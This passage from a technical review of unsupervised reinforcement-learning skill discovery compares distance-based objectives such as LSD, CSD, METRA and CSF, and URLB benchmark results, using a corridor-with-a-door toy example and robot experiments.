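The gain over the best single discriminator is 9.1 percentage points, which Cui and colleagues report as an 18.3% relative improvement. They give one figure per design and no spread over repeated training runs. Their reward also included penalties for effort, collisions and bouncing, which restrict the skills in ways that pure skill discovery doesn't. The bins of speed and tilt don't measure how far the robot went, so a robot that trots in small circles at many speeds would score well. This makes the result evidence about varied movement more than about reach. Methods that reward distance travelled,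 such as LSD, CSD and METRA, change the objective itself.

### How to inspect a skill set

A rising reward is poor evidence that an agent is spreading, as the quadruped shows. The simplest check is to plot trajectories. Jiang and colleagues ran each skill 20 times in their mazes and coloured each path by skill. For robots, they plotted position against time. A flat line means the robot is holding a pose, a steady slope means it is travelling, and lines from one skill that fan out mean the skill doesn't reliably do one thing.

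Counting regions gives a number, but it needs a second one beside it. Jiang and colleagues divided the space into cells and computed both the share of cells that at least one skill visits and the mutual information between skills and cells. Three sets of ten skills in the corridor, each walking to a cell and staying there for the rest of 1,000 steps, show why both are necessary:

| Where the ten skills stop | Cells visited | Mutual information |
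|---|---|---|
| Cells 1 to 10, one each | 10 | 2.27 nats |
| All in cell 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Cells 10, 20 and so on up to 100 | 100 | 2.18 nats |

Mutual information and coverage are both needed to evaluate the skills, because the skills that never leave the first ten cells score highest on mutual information, and ten copies of one skill score as well on coverage as ten different ones.

Both numbers depend on the size of the cells. If the inspector divides the corridor into blocks of ten, the skills that stop in cells 1 to 10 all fall into one block, and their mutual information drops from 2.27 to zero. For a robot, the choice of variables matters even more, since the same skills can differ in joint angle but not in position. An inspector measuring reach should count positions, whatever variables the discriminator used in training.

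Comparing a trained policy with a random one shows how much of the coverage is due to training. Campos and colleagues used a policy with random weights, Kamienny and colleagues used random actions, and Eysenbach and colleagues used untrained skills. These baselines can behave differently, so it is safer to try more than one. Randomness in a trained policy's actions also adds coverage, so Kamienny and colleagues switched it off before counting. The trained and random policies should also get the same number of runs, because each extra run of a random policy can reach somewhere new.

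Two further checks follow from the maze experiments. Running the training from several starting points shows whether the skills reflect the environment or just the place where the agent began. Comparing the final skills with a record of all the states visited during training shows exploration degradation. If the record contains cells past the door but no final skill goes there, the agent got through the door at some point, and an inspector who looked only at the final skills would miss that.

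## Rewarding distance travelled

Some researchers have changed the objective so that a skill's reward grows with the distance it travels and is zero if it stands still, rather than adding trees of skills or exploration bonuses to mutual information. Their methods differ mainly in how they measure distance.

### Why mutual information ignores scale

Suppose two equally likely skills make a robot hold two poses that differ only in that one foot is a centimetre further forward. If the discriminator always sees the difference, the mutual information is log 2 = 0.69 nats. Two skills that take the robot to places a kilometre apart also give 0.69 nats. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, give the general rule:

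I(S; Z) = I(f(S); Z)

Here f is any function that relabels states without merging any two of them, such as multiplying every position by 100,000. An observer who knows f can undo it, so the skill label is as easy to guess afterwards as before. The distance between two skills' states matters only when noise makes the states hard to tell apart. If the foot's position wobbles by a millimetre, a centimetre between the states is enough to distinguish the skills.

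Many skill sets can maximize mutual information equally well, and training tends to settle on one that is easy to learn. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill* (2022) argues that these are usually simple, static skills, because small changes of pose are easier to learn than large movements. In its tests on the Ant, DIAYN and DADS with continuous skill labels learned only poses unless the designer restricted which features could be used to tell the skills apart.

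### LSD: a limit on how fast the representation can change

The 2022 paper's method, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), starts from a version of VIC with continuous labels. A network φ turns each state into a short list of numbers, as long as the label z. The discriminator guesses the label from the change Δ = φ(last state) − φ(first state). If its guess is a normal distribution with variance one centred on Δ, the score is, apart from a constant:

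Δ · z − ½ ‖Δ‖²

The first part rewards a change in the direction of the label, and the second penalises the size of the change, so the score is highest when Δ equals z. With a one-dimensional label of 2, a change of 2 scores 2 and a change of 20 scores −160. Nothing limits how steep φ can be, so a slight bend of one knee can produce the ideal change of 2, and moving further cannot raise the score.

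LSD keeps only the first part. By itself that part would be useless, because the network could raise it forever by multiplying φ by larger numbers. LSD therefore limits φ:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for any two states x and y

This is a Lipschitz constraint. If the state is a position in metres and the label has length one, a skill that moves the robot a centimetre can now earn a reward of at most 0.01, and one that moves it a kilometre can earn up to 1,000.

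The training loop is:

1. Draw a label z, usually two numbers from a normal distribution, and run the policy with it for an episode.
2. Give each step a reward of (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, where s′ is the next state. Over an episode the intermediate values of φ cancel, which leaves Δ · z.
3. Update φ to increase the same quantity, and rescale the network's weights so that its slope stays within the limit.
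4. Update the policy with soft actor-critic.

LSD has the same components and settings as DIAYN, so it is no harder to run.

With a fixed number of labels, the way the designer encodes them affects whether skills learn to reach different states. The usual code for the third of ten labels is a list with 1 in third place and 0 everywhere else. The average of the ten codes is then positive in every place, so a single distant state can earn reward for all ten skills. In the corridor, the best solution would send all ten to the far end. LSD replaces each 0 with −1/9, which makes the average zero, so skills that all end in the same state earn nothing on average.

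Over eight runs of each experiment in five simulated environments, LSD covered more of the state space than DIAYN, DADS and IBOL, an earlier method with two levels of policy. However, LSD measures straight-line distance between lists of state variables, so a radian of knee bend counts the same as a metre of travel. The researchers rescaled the variables for the walking robots to reduce this effect, but the choice of scale still partly determines which movements the reward favours.

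### CSD: counting hard-to-control changes as longer

Park and colleagues trained LSD and DIAYN without a task reward in FetchPush, a simulated task with a robot arm and an object it can push. Both learned to move the gripper in different directions and ignored the object. Moving the gripper 20 centimetres through empty air adds as much straight-line distance as pushing the object 20 centimetres, but it is much easier to learn.

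Their method, Controllability-aware Skill Discovery (CSD), keeps LSD's reward but replaces the straight-line distance in the limit with a learned one:

d(s, s′) = −log p(s′ | s)

Here p(s′ | s) is the probability that the current skills move the agent from s to s′, so the distance is longer for rarer changes. CSD trains a second network to estimate these probabilities as the agent learns the skills, so the distances change as the agent improves. It enforces the limit with a penalty on φ. The penalty's weight rises when φ changes by more than d allows and falls when φ changes by less.

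This d is not a proper distance, since the way there and the way back can have different lengths. Park and colleagues prove that this does no harm, because the limit on φ behaves as if d were replaced by a proper distance that is never larger than d. For example, if the direct route from cell 1 to cell 3 had length 10 but the route through cell 2 had length 2, φ could change by at most 2 between cells 1 and 3.

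In the corridor, suppose the current skills step left or right from ordinary cells with probability 0.5 each, and step through the door in either direction with probability 0.001. An ordinary step then has a length of 0.69, and a step through the door has a length of 6.91, about ten times as long. Once the agent has learned to step through the door half the time, the length of that step falls to 0.69 and the extra reward disappears. The reward is therefore larger for steps the agent can't yet make reliably.

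The limit applies in both directions. If an agent that gets through the door always steps straight back, the return step has probability 1 and length −log 1 = 0. φ must then be equal on both sides, so going through the door adds no distance until some skill learns to stay beyond it.

In FetchPush, CSD learned to push the object in many directions using a skill label of two numbers. Park and colleagues believe it was the first skill-discovery method to learn varied object manipulation in the Fetch environment without a designer directing the agent's attention to the object. They report better results than earlier methods in six environments with robot arms or walking robots. The FetchPush result is direct evidence that a skill reward can extend an agent's control beyond its own body.

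### METRA: counting steps

Straight-line distance between camera images is a poor measure of how far an agent has moved. A moving shadow can change thousands of pixels, while a robot that crosses a plain floor may change very few. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another, which depends on how the world works rather than on how the designer describes a state.

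METRA's derivation starts from mutual information, which is the KL divergence between the distribution of real state-label pairs and the distribution of pairs whose labels have been shuffled at random. METRA replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Park and colleagues call the result the Wasserstein dependency measure.

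Suppose two equally likely skills put the agent in cells 1 and 100. If probability can move only between cells, not between skills, turning the real pairing of skills and cells into the shuffled one means moving a quarter of the probability from cell 1 to cell 100 and another quarter from cell 100 to cell 1. Multiplying the probability moved by the distance gives 0.5 × 99 = 49.5. If the skills put the agent in cells 1 and 2, the result is 0.5. The mutual information is 0.69 nats in both cases.

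Three simplifications turn this measure into a reward:

1. Rewrite the Wasserstein distance as a search for a scoring function with limited slope that gives high scores to real pairs of state and label and low scores to shuffled ones.
2. Let the score be φ(s) · z, so that only φ needs training.
3. Consider only the last state of the episode, as VIC does, and split the total into steps.

The outcome is LSD's reward with a different limit:

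r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, where ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for any two states one step apart

Limiting how much φ changes in a single step is enough to limit how much it changes over longer routes. Because φ changes by at most 1 per step, it differs by at most k between two states whose shortest route takes k steps.

Each round of training collects eight episodes, each with its own label. The program then updates φ to increase

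(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z + λ · min( 0.001, 1 − ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖² )

where λ is the weight of the penalty for breaking the limit. It starts at 30 and adjusts itself as in CSD. Finally, soft actor-critic trains the policy on r.

The label usually has far fewer numbers than the state, so φ must discard most of the state. Park and colleagues prove, for a squared and simplified version of the objective, that φ then keeps the directions in which the reachable states are most spread out, measured by travel time. If the reachable area is an ellipse 100 steps long and 10 wide, a one-number label encodes position along the long axis. This is principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data by its widest directions, applied to travel time.

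### What the door is worth in steps

In the corridor, φ can change by at most 1 per move, and the best φ rises by 1 from each cell to the next. METRA scales continuous labels to length one, so in one dimension the only labels are +1 and −1. The skill with label +1 earns 1 for each step to the right, 0 for standing still and −1 for each step back. If the episode is long enough, it can earn up to 49 with the door shut, by walking to cell 50, and up to 99 with the door open. The skill with label −1 starts against the left wall, so the most it can earn is 0, by staying there.

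So the door adds 50 to the outward skill's reward, or 25 averaged over the two skills. The state-entropy reward grows by less with each extra cell, but METRA's grows by 1 every time. A corridor of 200 cells would give 199 and one of 1,000 would give 999. In an endless corridor, only the length of the episode limits the reward.

Short episodes and discounting weaken the incentive to open the door. In a 50-step episode, the outward skill earns 49 with the door shut and 50 with it open, a difference of only 1. Park and colleagues also train with a discount factor of 0.99. Even in longer episodes, this limits the outward skill's discounted reward to 38.9 with the door shut and 63.0 with it open, and the reward could not exceed 100 however long the corridor was.

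Temporal distance does remove two of the problems with state entropy:

- Under state entropy, a lamp that the agent can switch on and off in one step is worth as much as the door. Under METRA, it adds at most 1 to the outward skill's reward, and the door adds 50.
- Suppose the state describes the cells past the door as a tenth of the normal distance apart. LSD's maximum rises only from 49 to 54 when the door opens. METRA's still rises to 99, because walking there takes as many steps as before.

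But having many labels doesn't guarantee many behaviours. With ten zero-centred labels, the best arrangement puts five skills at each end of the corridor, which has only one long direction to spread them along. The same arrangement is best for the sum of Wasserstein distances that Yang and colleagues analysed.

The reward can also undervalue places that are hard to reach but easy to leave. Distance in φ's space is the same in both directions, so the shorter of the two routes sets the limit, as Park and colleagues note. If a chute in cell 100 drops the agent back into cell 1 in a single step, the outward skill can earn at most 50, by stopping in cell 51, and the door is again worth only 1.

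METRA's reward doesn't help the agent open the door the first time, since φ learns only from states the agent has visited. It may still make opening it easier than DIAYN does. The outward skill stays at cell 50 for the rest of the episode, trying somewhat random actions. DIAYN's reward also falls to zero in a state that the discriminator doesn't recognise, which is the stalling that the EDL paper describes. METRA's φ rises along the corridor and will probably keep rising a little in cell 51, which would give some reward to the first skill that gets through the door.

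### What METRA's robots did

Park and colleagues tested METRA in five environments. For the Ant and the half-cheetah, the agent saw the state variables. For a four-legged Quadruped, a two-legged Humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen, it saw only 64 × 64 pixel colour images. They compared it with 11 earlier methods and gave none of them hints about which variables mattered.

The METRA paper measured coverage by running 48 randomly drawn skills, with no randomness in the actions, and counting the unit squares of floor that the robot entered. For the half-cheetah it counted unit lengths, and in the kitchen it counted how many of six preset tasks, such as opening the microwave, the skills happened to complete. Over eight training runs, METRA had the highest coverage in most environments.

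The largest difference was on the image-based walking robots. METRA's skills sent the Quadruped and the Humanoid in many directions from the start, and METRA was the only method tested that learned to move them around. LSD made robots travel when given the state variables, but it failed with images. Park and colleagues did not run DADS on images, because predicting whole pictures takes too much computing time.

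The METRA paper also compared METRA with methods that only explore, including APT. It gave these methods an easier test, counting every place the robot had visited at any time during training, and matched the methods by running time. They still covered fewer places than METRA on the Ant and the image-based Humanoid, where their behaviour looked chaotic. A robot has almost endless combinations of joint angles, so a reward for new states can keep rewarding new poses. METRA's φ, which outputs two numbers, instead learned the x and y position of both robots, although the Humanoid saw only images.

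However, the designers had coloured the floor with a gradient so that the agent could infer its location from the image. On a plain floor, most places would look alike to an agent that saw only the image. The walking tests also used open floors, so they are good evidence that METRA makes robots travel but provide little evidence about how it handles bottlenecks such as the corridor's door.

Park and colleagues tried continuous labels of one, two and four numbers and sets of 2 to 24 discrete labels on the Ant and the half-cheetah. The skills generally became more diverse as the continuous labels got longer or the discrete sets got larger. With discrete labels, some METRA skills were backflips or static poses. A distance reward can still produce static skills when there are more labels than useful directions.

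### Does distance explain the gain?

Zheng and colleagues argue that METRA's success can be largely explained without Wasserstein distances. They look separately at how METRA trains φ and how it trains the policy.

Zheng and colleagues show that METRA's penalty on long steps in φ is a quadratic approximation of the second part of the mutual-information reward, the logarithm of an average over other labels. With two-number labels, a step of length 1 in φ gives 0.236 under the exact formula and 0.25 under the approximation. A step of length 3 gives 1.59 and 2.25, so the approximation is close only for short steps, but METRA keeps most of its steps near length 1. When they replaced METRA's loss for φ with the mutual-information version on the Ant, coverage was as good as before.

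For the policy, METRA drops that second part, and Zheng and colleagues show that the remaining reward is approximately a lower bound on a difference:

I(S, S′; Z) − I(S, S′; φ(S′) − φ(S))

The first term is the mutual information between the label and the agent's moves. The second is the information that the change in φ carries about those moves. Subtracting it makes the objective an information bottleneck, which keeps only the information relevant to some purpose. On this reading, METRA maximises mutual information plus an exploration bonus.

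Their own method failed to discover skills on the Ant once the missing part was restored. This agrees with Park and colleagues' main practical claim, that mutual information alone gives agents too little incentive to travel. It is still disputed whether METRA's extra incentive needs a theory of distance to explain it.

Zheng and colleagues also argue that METRA limits the squared step length in φ only on average, because it uses one penalty weight λ for all pairs of states. After 20 million training steps on the Ant, the average was 0.988, but some individual squared step lengths exceeded the limit of 1.

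If the limit in the corridor applied only on average, the agent could offset longer steps by standing still on others. The reward would then grow with the square root of the distance. With two labels and 1,000-step episodes, the outward skill could earn 313 with the door shut and 445 with it open, an increase of 42% instead of a doubling.

Zheng and colleagues, however, ignore the 0.001 in METRA's min(0.001, …) term because it is small. That small value stops short steps from making up for long ones, since a short step can offset only 0.001 of a longer step's excess. With this cap, the outward skill's maximum is 49.97 with the door shut and 99.95 with it open. The figures of 49 and 99 are therefore close to what METRA's formula allows, even if a real network sometimes exceeds the limit.

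Zheng and colleagues' own method, Contrastive Successor Features (CSF), trains φ on both parts of the mutual-information reward, with the second part multiplied by 5. The policy's reward is only the first part, as in METRA. The second part stops φ from growing without limit, so CSF doesn't need λ. CSF also replaces the usual estimate of future reward with an estimate of the total future change in φ, from which it can compute future reward for any label.

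CSF gives the corridor's door a similar value. For a step that only the outward skill takes, the balance between the two parts sets the change in φ at 0.203. The outward skill earns 9.9 with the door shut and 20.1 with it open. These rewards are smaller than METRA's only because φ is on a smaller scale. Each further cell still adds the same amount.

Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on METRA's five environments and on Robobin, a simulated robot arm that reaches for and pushes objects. Over ten runs, coverage was about the same in four of the six. CSF did much better on Robobin and METRA did better on the Quadruped. When the methods had to reach a goal without further training, CSF was slightly behind on the Quadruped, the Humanoid and the kitchen, and ahead on the Ant.

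CSF and METRA didn't always use the same kind of label. On the Humanoid, CSF's labels had eight numbers and METRA's had two. In the kitchen, CSF's labels had four numbers, while METRA used 24 discrete labels. The comparison is good evidence that CSF can replace METRA in most of these environments, but it can't show that the two objectives would behave identically with the same labels.

Both methods reward the change in φ multiplied by the label, and this form seems essential. Zheng and colleagues tried three other ways of scoring a transition against a label, and coverage on the Ant collapsed with each one. The formula used to train the policy is a better guide than the theory behind it to whether a skill reward will push an agent outward.

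### Distance rewards since 2025

Recent work has changed how agents learn these rewards and measure distance, and some follow-ups use human guidance to decide which differences matter. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that walking north and walking east on an open floor are the same skill apart from a rotation, though METRA has to learn them separately.

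GISD comes with a proof that if the world's dynamics, the starting states, the skill labels and the distance all stay the same under a rotation, then at least one optimal solution to the Wasserstein objective does too. A designer can therefore search only among solutions with that symmetry without losing any reward. GISD builds φ from features that turn when the robot turns, and rotating the label rotates the skill. In the reported experiments on walking robots, which saw either state variables or images, GISD achieved broader coverage and learned new tasks faster than a strong distance-based method.

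By the theorem, the best achievable reward stays the same, so the wider coverage must come from finding good skills more efficiently. The symmetry assumption is also strict. The corridor has no symmetry to exploit, because the agent starts at one end and only one direction leads away from the start. Adding a wall with a single door to an open floor would break its rotational symmetry.

Distance rewards also work without skill labels. A 2025 method called ETD gives an agent a reward equal to the smallest temporal distance between its current state and any earlier state in the episode. In the corridor, a new cell is always one step from the nearest visited cell, so it earns 1, while a revisited cell earns 0. The total reward per episode is at most 49 with the door shut and 99 with it open, the same as for METRA's outward skill.

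*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-TeC, which trains one network that takes a state and action and another that takes a future state. Training makes the two outputs similar when the future state followed that state and action in a stored episode, and dissimilar otherwise. The reward is the distance between the output for the current state and action and the output for a later state from the same episode, so the agent gets more reward where its future is hard to predict. C-TeC uses neither ETD's explicit distance nor its memory of the episode.

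With perfect networks, the average reward would be:

H(future state | s, a) + average of log p(future state)

The first term is larger when many different futures could follow, and the second is larger when those futures lie in places that appear often in the stored experience. Mohamed and colleagues note that this favours states that are distant in time but that the agent has visited, over states it has never seen.

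This version would discourage the corridor agent from moving past the door, because the reward is highest when an action's possible futures match the proportions in the agent's stored experience. Suppose 99% of that experience covers the near side evenly and 1% covers the far side evenly. An action whose possible futures spread evenly over the near side has a reward of −0.01. If the futures spread evenly over all 100 cells, the reward is −1.61, and if they all lie past the door, it is −4.61.

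In practice, C-TeC agents do spread. Mohamed and colleagues report state-of-the-art coverage in mazes for the Ant and a Humanoid, in robot-arm tasks and in Craftax-Classic, a game of gathering and crafting. The networks' errors probably help, because the reward is also higher where a network has not yet learned which futures follow. Mohamed and colleagues found that the method performed badly when they replaced its two separate networks with one combined network, much as Zheng and colleagues found with CSF. Random noise on a screen did not distract the agent, since fresh noise at every step doesn't help a network match futures to states.

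The stored experience also changes as the agent trains, and so do the futures that count as familiar. In a simplified analysis, Mohamed and colleagues found no stable distribution of visited states that an agent could easily reach in most worlds. An agent trained with C-TeC is therefore unlikely to settle into a fixed territory during training, although the analysis doesn't show that its territory keeps growing.

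## Measuring whether wider reach becomes capability

An agent that can open the corridor's door has more reach than one that can't, but it is more capable only if it also learns new tasks faster.

### Reward-free practice, then a short test

URLB made this kind of comparison standard in 2021. Laskin and colleagues chose three simulated robots and four tasks for each:

- Walker, a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane, has to stand, walk, run or flip.
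- Quadruped, a four-legged robot, has to stand, walk, run or jump.
- Jaco, a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper, has to reach one of four positions.

An agent first trains with one robot for up to two million reward-free steps. For each task, the program then copies the agent's networks into a new agent, which trains for 100,000 steps with that task's reward. Each score is a percentage of what the same learning algorithm achieves after training from scratch on the task for two million steps, and the benchmark counts as solved when an agent scores close to 100%. As a control, an agent with random starting weights also trains for 100,000 steps with the task's reward.

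Reward-free pretraining takes two million steps, as many as learning one task from scratch, so it can only save steps over several tasks. If it worked perfectly, an agent would need 2.4 million steps to learn all four tasks for one robot, compared with 8 million without pretraining.

Laskin and colleagues compared eight methods that used the same learning algorithm and differed only in their intrinsic reward, with ten runs per task. Three reward novelty, measured as prediction error or disagreement between predictors (ICM, RND and Disagreement). Two reward state entropy (APT and ProtoRL), and three learn skills (DIAYN, APS and a version of Lee and colleagues' state-coverage method).

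### What URLB found in 2021

None of the eight methods solved the benchmark, and the best ones scored 40% to 70%. When the agents received the robot's state variables, those with random initial weights did about as well as most of the pretrained ones. Pretraining helped more when the agents saw only camera images, probably because agents with random initial weights also had to learn to interpret the images. Most methods still scored 20% to 50% lower with images than with state variables.

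Longer pretraining often didn't help either. In nine of 18 comparisons, the score stayed level or fell as the reward-free phase got longer, which Laskin and colleagues considered perhaps the biggest drawback of these methods. RND's results on two tasks show both patterns:

| Agent | Quadruped, walking | Arm, reaching bottom right |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 229 | 117 |
| RND, 100,000 reward-free steps | 229 | 161 |
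| RND, 2 million reward-free steps | 826 | 100 |

The quadruped learned something useful for walking from the extra practice, but the arm was slightly worse at reaching than an agent with no practice.

The skill-learning methods as a whole trailed the other two groups, with an early exception. After 100,000 reward-free steps, APS, which combines a skill reward with APT's entropy reward, led on all four quadruped tasks. It scored 664 on walking, where no other method scored above 265, but RND had overtaken APS by two million steps. DIAYN had 16 labels in these tests, so its reward could not exceed log 16 = 2.77 nats.

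### A world model and the 2022 jump

The largest improvement on the image version came from changing what the agent keeps after pretraining. In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022), the agent uses the data it collects while exploring to train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. It keeps this model for the short test phase, so it can practise the task inside the model as well as in the simulator.

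| Agent | Score on the image version |
|---|---|
| No world model, no pretraining | 17.7% |
| World model, no pretraining | 28.2% |
| Disagreement, the best method from 2021 | 39.0% |
| World model with an earlier exploration method, Plan2Explore | 76.6% |
| The same, keeping only the useful networks | 83.1% |
| The same, also planning with the world model | 88.9% |
| Full method, with a different exploration reward | 93.6% |

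A world model without reward-free practice scored only 28%, so the exploration data mattered a lot. The networks that had learned to pursue the exploration reward mattered less. Rajeswar and colleagues always keep the world model and discard the critic, the network that estimates future reward, because it learned to predict the exploration reward instead of the task reward. They keep the exploring policy for the two walking robots, whose tasks give feedback on almost every movement. They discard it for the arm, because the arm's tasks give a reward only near the target, and a policy that keeps driving the arm away from its starting position might miss the target.

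A habit of moving outwards can therefore hurt an agent on a task near its starting point. In the corridor, an agent trained to walk to cell 100 would have to unlearn that habit before it could learn to stop in cell 5, although a model of the corridor would help with both tasks.

Rajeswar and colleagues also found that, with a world model, longer practice improved scores for all three families of reward. The best kind of practice depended on the later tasks. Novelty and entropy rewards worked better on the walking robots, while skill rewards and purely random actions worked better on the arm.

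### SD3 and the limits of distance

In 2025, Xiao and colleagues compared 13 agents over 1,560 runs on the version with state variables. Their own method, SD3, rewards skills for occupying different regions and adds a bonus for states new to each skill. It had the highest interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the runs), at 77.37%.

SD3 had a small lead over BeCL, which uses contrastive learning to separate skills and scored 75.38%, and CIC, which scored 75.19%. SD3 had the highest average on only four of the 12 tasks, and on one of them, the walker's running task, it beat CIC 451 to 450.

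Averaging each robot's four task scores in the results of Xiao and colleagues gives a clearer picture of what reach is worth:

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 628 | 254 | 100 |
| DIAYN | 446 | 517 | 18 |
| CSD | 720 | 350 | 115 |
| METRA | 652 | 353 | 143 |
| RND | 648 | 605 | 100 |
| SD3 | 723 | 687 | 149 |

DIAYN doubled the quadruped's score but left the other two robots with lower scores than a random start. METRA, whose skills travel much further than DIAYN's on open floors, did better than DIAYN on the walker and the arm but worse on the quadruped. Its overall score was 61.0%, below the 67.7% of APT, which only explores. In this test, a reward for distance did not reliably give an agent a better start.

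The test may undervalue skills for moving around. Xiao and colleagues followed URLB's standard procedure and started each agent from one randomly chosen skill. If a robot has learned to walk in many directions, one random skill keeps only one of those directions, and a task such as flipping may not need any of them. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine's theorem about the best starting point concerns the average over all skills, so it guarantees nothing about a single skill.

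Scores from different publications are also hard to compare. RND's quadruped scored 826 on walking in the 2021 results but 517 when Xiao and colleagues reran it. For the image version, they gave every method a world model and left out the arm. SD3 scored 93.4% on the walker and 77.6% on the quadruped, while METRA scored 53.5% on the quadruped. These scores can't be compared directly with the 93.6% from 2022, which includes the arm and uses a different adaptation method.

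### DIAYN's own downstream tests

DIAYN's low URLB scores contrast with the results of tests that Eysenbach and colleagues ran in 2018. In the first test, they scored all the learned skills on a robot's usual benchmark task, picked the best, and continued training it with the task reward, starting from copies of its policy and critic. The half-cheetah, hopper and ant all learned faster than they did from random weights.

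Choosing the best skill helps DIAYN more than choosing one at random, but it uses experience with the task reward. Trying 50 skills for one 1,000-step episode each would take 50,000 steps, half of URLB's budget. Eysenbach and colleagues left pretraining steps out of the comparison because practice without the task reward may be free or may serve many tasks. That is reasonable if the task reward is harder to get than experience, but the test then measures how much task feedback pretraining saves, not how much total experience.

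The second test kept all the skills and trained a controller to choose among them. The half-cheetah had to jump over hurdles, and its controller chose a skill every ten steps. The ant had the waypoint task from the centre-of-mass experiment, and its controller chose a skill every 100 steps. On both tasks, the controllers using DIAYN's skills did better than three algorithms that learned from scratch, one of which had an exploration bonus.

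These results are evidence that DIAYN's skills can be useful building blocks, but they don't establish that its reward is a good way to produce them, because none of the competing agents had any pretraining. The controller also had an easier problem, since it makes ten choices for the ant in a 1,000-step episode, while an ordinary policy makes 1,000. Making fewer choices makes a rare reward easier to find, whatever the skills are.

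### Skills learned one after another

The waypoint controller reuses finished skills, but the skills themselves don't build on each other, because DIAYN trains them all at once. Shafiullah and Pinto (2022), in *One After Another*, trained them in sequence instead. Their method, DISk, gives each skill its own network and freezes it when training ends. The objective for the newest skill M is:

H(states of all skills so far) − H(states of skill M) + H(actions of skill M, given the state)

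The first term rewards a skill for going where earlier ones haven't, the second for being consistent, and the third for varying its actions. In practice, the program estimates the first two terms from distances:

r = β · (distance to nearby states of earlier skills) − α · (distance to nearby recent states of skill M)

Both distances are to the third-nearest stored state, and the program chooses α and β so that the two parts have similar sizes.

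Suppose earlier skills have stopped in cells 1 to 10 of the corridor, and distance is measured in cells. If we ignore the cells that skills cross on the way, a new skill that always stops in cell 50 earns 40β and one that always stops in cell 100 earns 90β, so the door is worth 50β. If the new skill stops in cell 100, the next one would do best in cell 55, halfway between the occupied cells 10 and 100.

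For their robots, however, Shafiullah and Pinto measured distance between velocities rather than positions. A new skill is therefore rewarded for moving the robot in a new direction or at a new speed, and it covers new ground because the robot keeps moving.

*One After Another: Learning Incremental Skills for a Changing World* tested DISk in worlds that changed during training. In one, 40 blocks surrounded the ant and disappeared in stages, at one of three rates, until it could walk in any direction. Off-DADS, a version of DADS that learns from stored experience, learned to leave through the first gap and largely ignored later ones. DISk's newer skills used the later openings. In another world, the ant had one disabled leg, and a different leg failed every million steps. Off-DADS worked best with the most recent injury and lost its earlier skills, while each frozen DISk skill still worked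 with the injury it was trained on.

To test capability, Shafiullah and Pinto trained a controller to send the ant to random points in a square 30 units wide. The controller usually learned the task within 100,000 to 200,000 steps with DISk's skills and in about 500,000 with Off-DADS's, but never with DIAYN's. These results come from three runs. DIAYN's failure can be explained by its discriminator, which was given the ant's velocity. DIAYN stopped improving once the discriminator could identify every skill.

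Each new DISk skill starts with the stored experience of earlier skills, rescored with its own reward, and this considerably improved the later skills. In a second experiment, on the ant, training the same separate networks in parallel instead of one after another left the skills much closer together, so training in sequence helped, not just having the extra networks.

This reuse of data could help with the door in the corridor. If one skill has opened it, the next can learn how from the recordings instead of waiting for another lucky attempt. But the new skill still has to learn the whole route in a new network, and it never runs the earlier skill as a first stage. UPSIDE comes closer to building on earlier skills in that sense, because each new skill in its tree begins at the end of an old one.

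DISk also did worse than DIAYN and Off-DADS on the half-cheetah. Shafiullah and Pinto attribute this partly to its use of a separate network for each skill, which keeps skills from sharing what they have in common. Freezing old skills prevents forgetting, but it also stops them from improving as the agent learns new ones.

### A growing repertoire on a real robot

Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, trained URSA directly on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. URSA has one network for all skills and stores a repertoire of 4,096 targets, each describing a behaviour by averages over time. For example, if a target records the fraction of time each foot touches the ground, (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) might be a limp.

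Whenever the robot does something safe, the program adds a description of it to the repertoire, then deletes the entry closest to another entry. Suppose a repertoire of four holds cells 1, 10, 11 and 30, and the agent reaches cell 51. Cells 10 and 11 are only one step apart, so the program deletes one of them and keeps cell 51. It then draws new targets from around the stored ones, so the agent practises returning to cell 51 and reaching places near it.

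This lets URSA turn a chance discovery into a lasting ability, but it has no reward for making the discovery. Grillotti and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the system can only explore behaviours it has already come across and may miss useful new ones.

After URSA had trained on five hours of data from a real robot, the researchers damaged the robot in several ways. A search procedure then tried skills from URSA's repertoire, using the results of each trial to choose the next. In one case the robot recovered within eight trials. The researchers also compared URSA with DayDreamer, which learns a single way of walking, and DOMiNiC, which learns eight skills that must all be nearly optimal. URSA did best in five of nine damage scenarios in simulation and three of five on the real robot. When a whole leg failed in simulation, DOMiNiC's small, high-quality set often worked better.

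The real-robot results come from two runs per method. In these tests, the robot also earned a reward for moving forward while staying stable, so URSA was not reward-free. The experiment is therefore evidence that a varied set of skills can help a robot cope with damage, but weaker evidence about what a pure skill-discovery reward would produce.

It also showed a difference between reaching a state and controlling it. When URSA's targets were forward and turning speeds, the robot tracked them less accurately the further they were from zero, especially forward speed. Grillotti and colleagues suggest that the robot had reached some speeds briefly but couldn't sustain them. Counting every speed it ever reached would overstate the range it could maintain on command.

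Sharing one network also left some of URSA's skills relying on the same legs, so one injury could disable many of them. Neither URSA nor DISk is a clear example of open-ended accumulation. DISk preserves its skills and learns from old data, while URSA preserves targets and keeps practising them, but neither method's experiments show skills combining into steadily harder ones.

### Whether reach brings knowledge

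An agent can also gain capability by learning facts about its world, and a reward for spreading across states doesn't always favour that. Viteri and colleagues compare policies by the evidence they collect. They count one policy as better informed than another if its record of a run can be used to simulate the records the other would have produced, whichever possible world is real, and the reverse isn't true.

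Their example for state entropy has a starting state and two later states, A and B. The agent doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. It has two actions at the start:

1. TEST takes it to A in the first world and to B in the second, so the result reveals which world is real.
2. RANDOM takes it to A or B with equal probability in both worlds, so the result reveals nothing.

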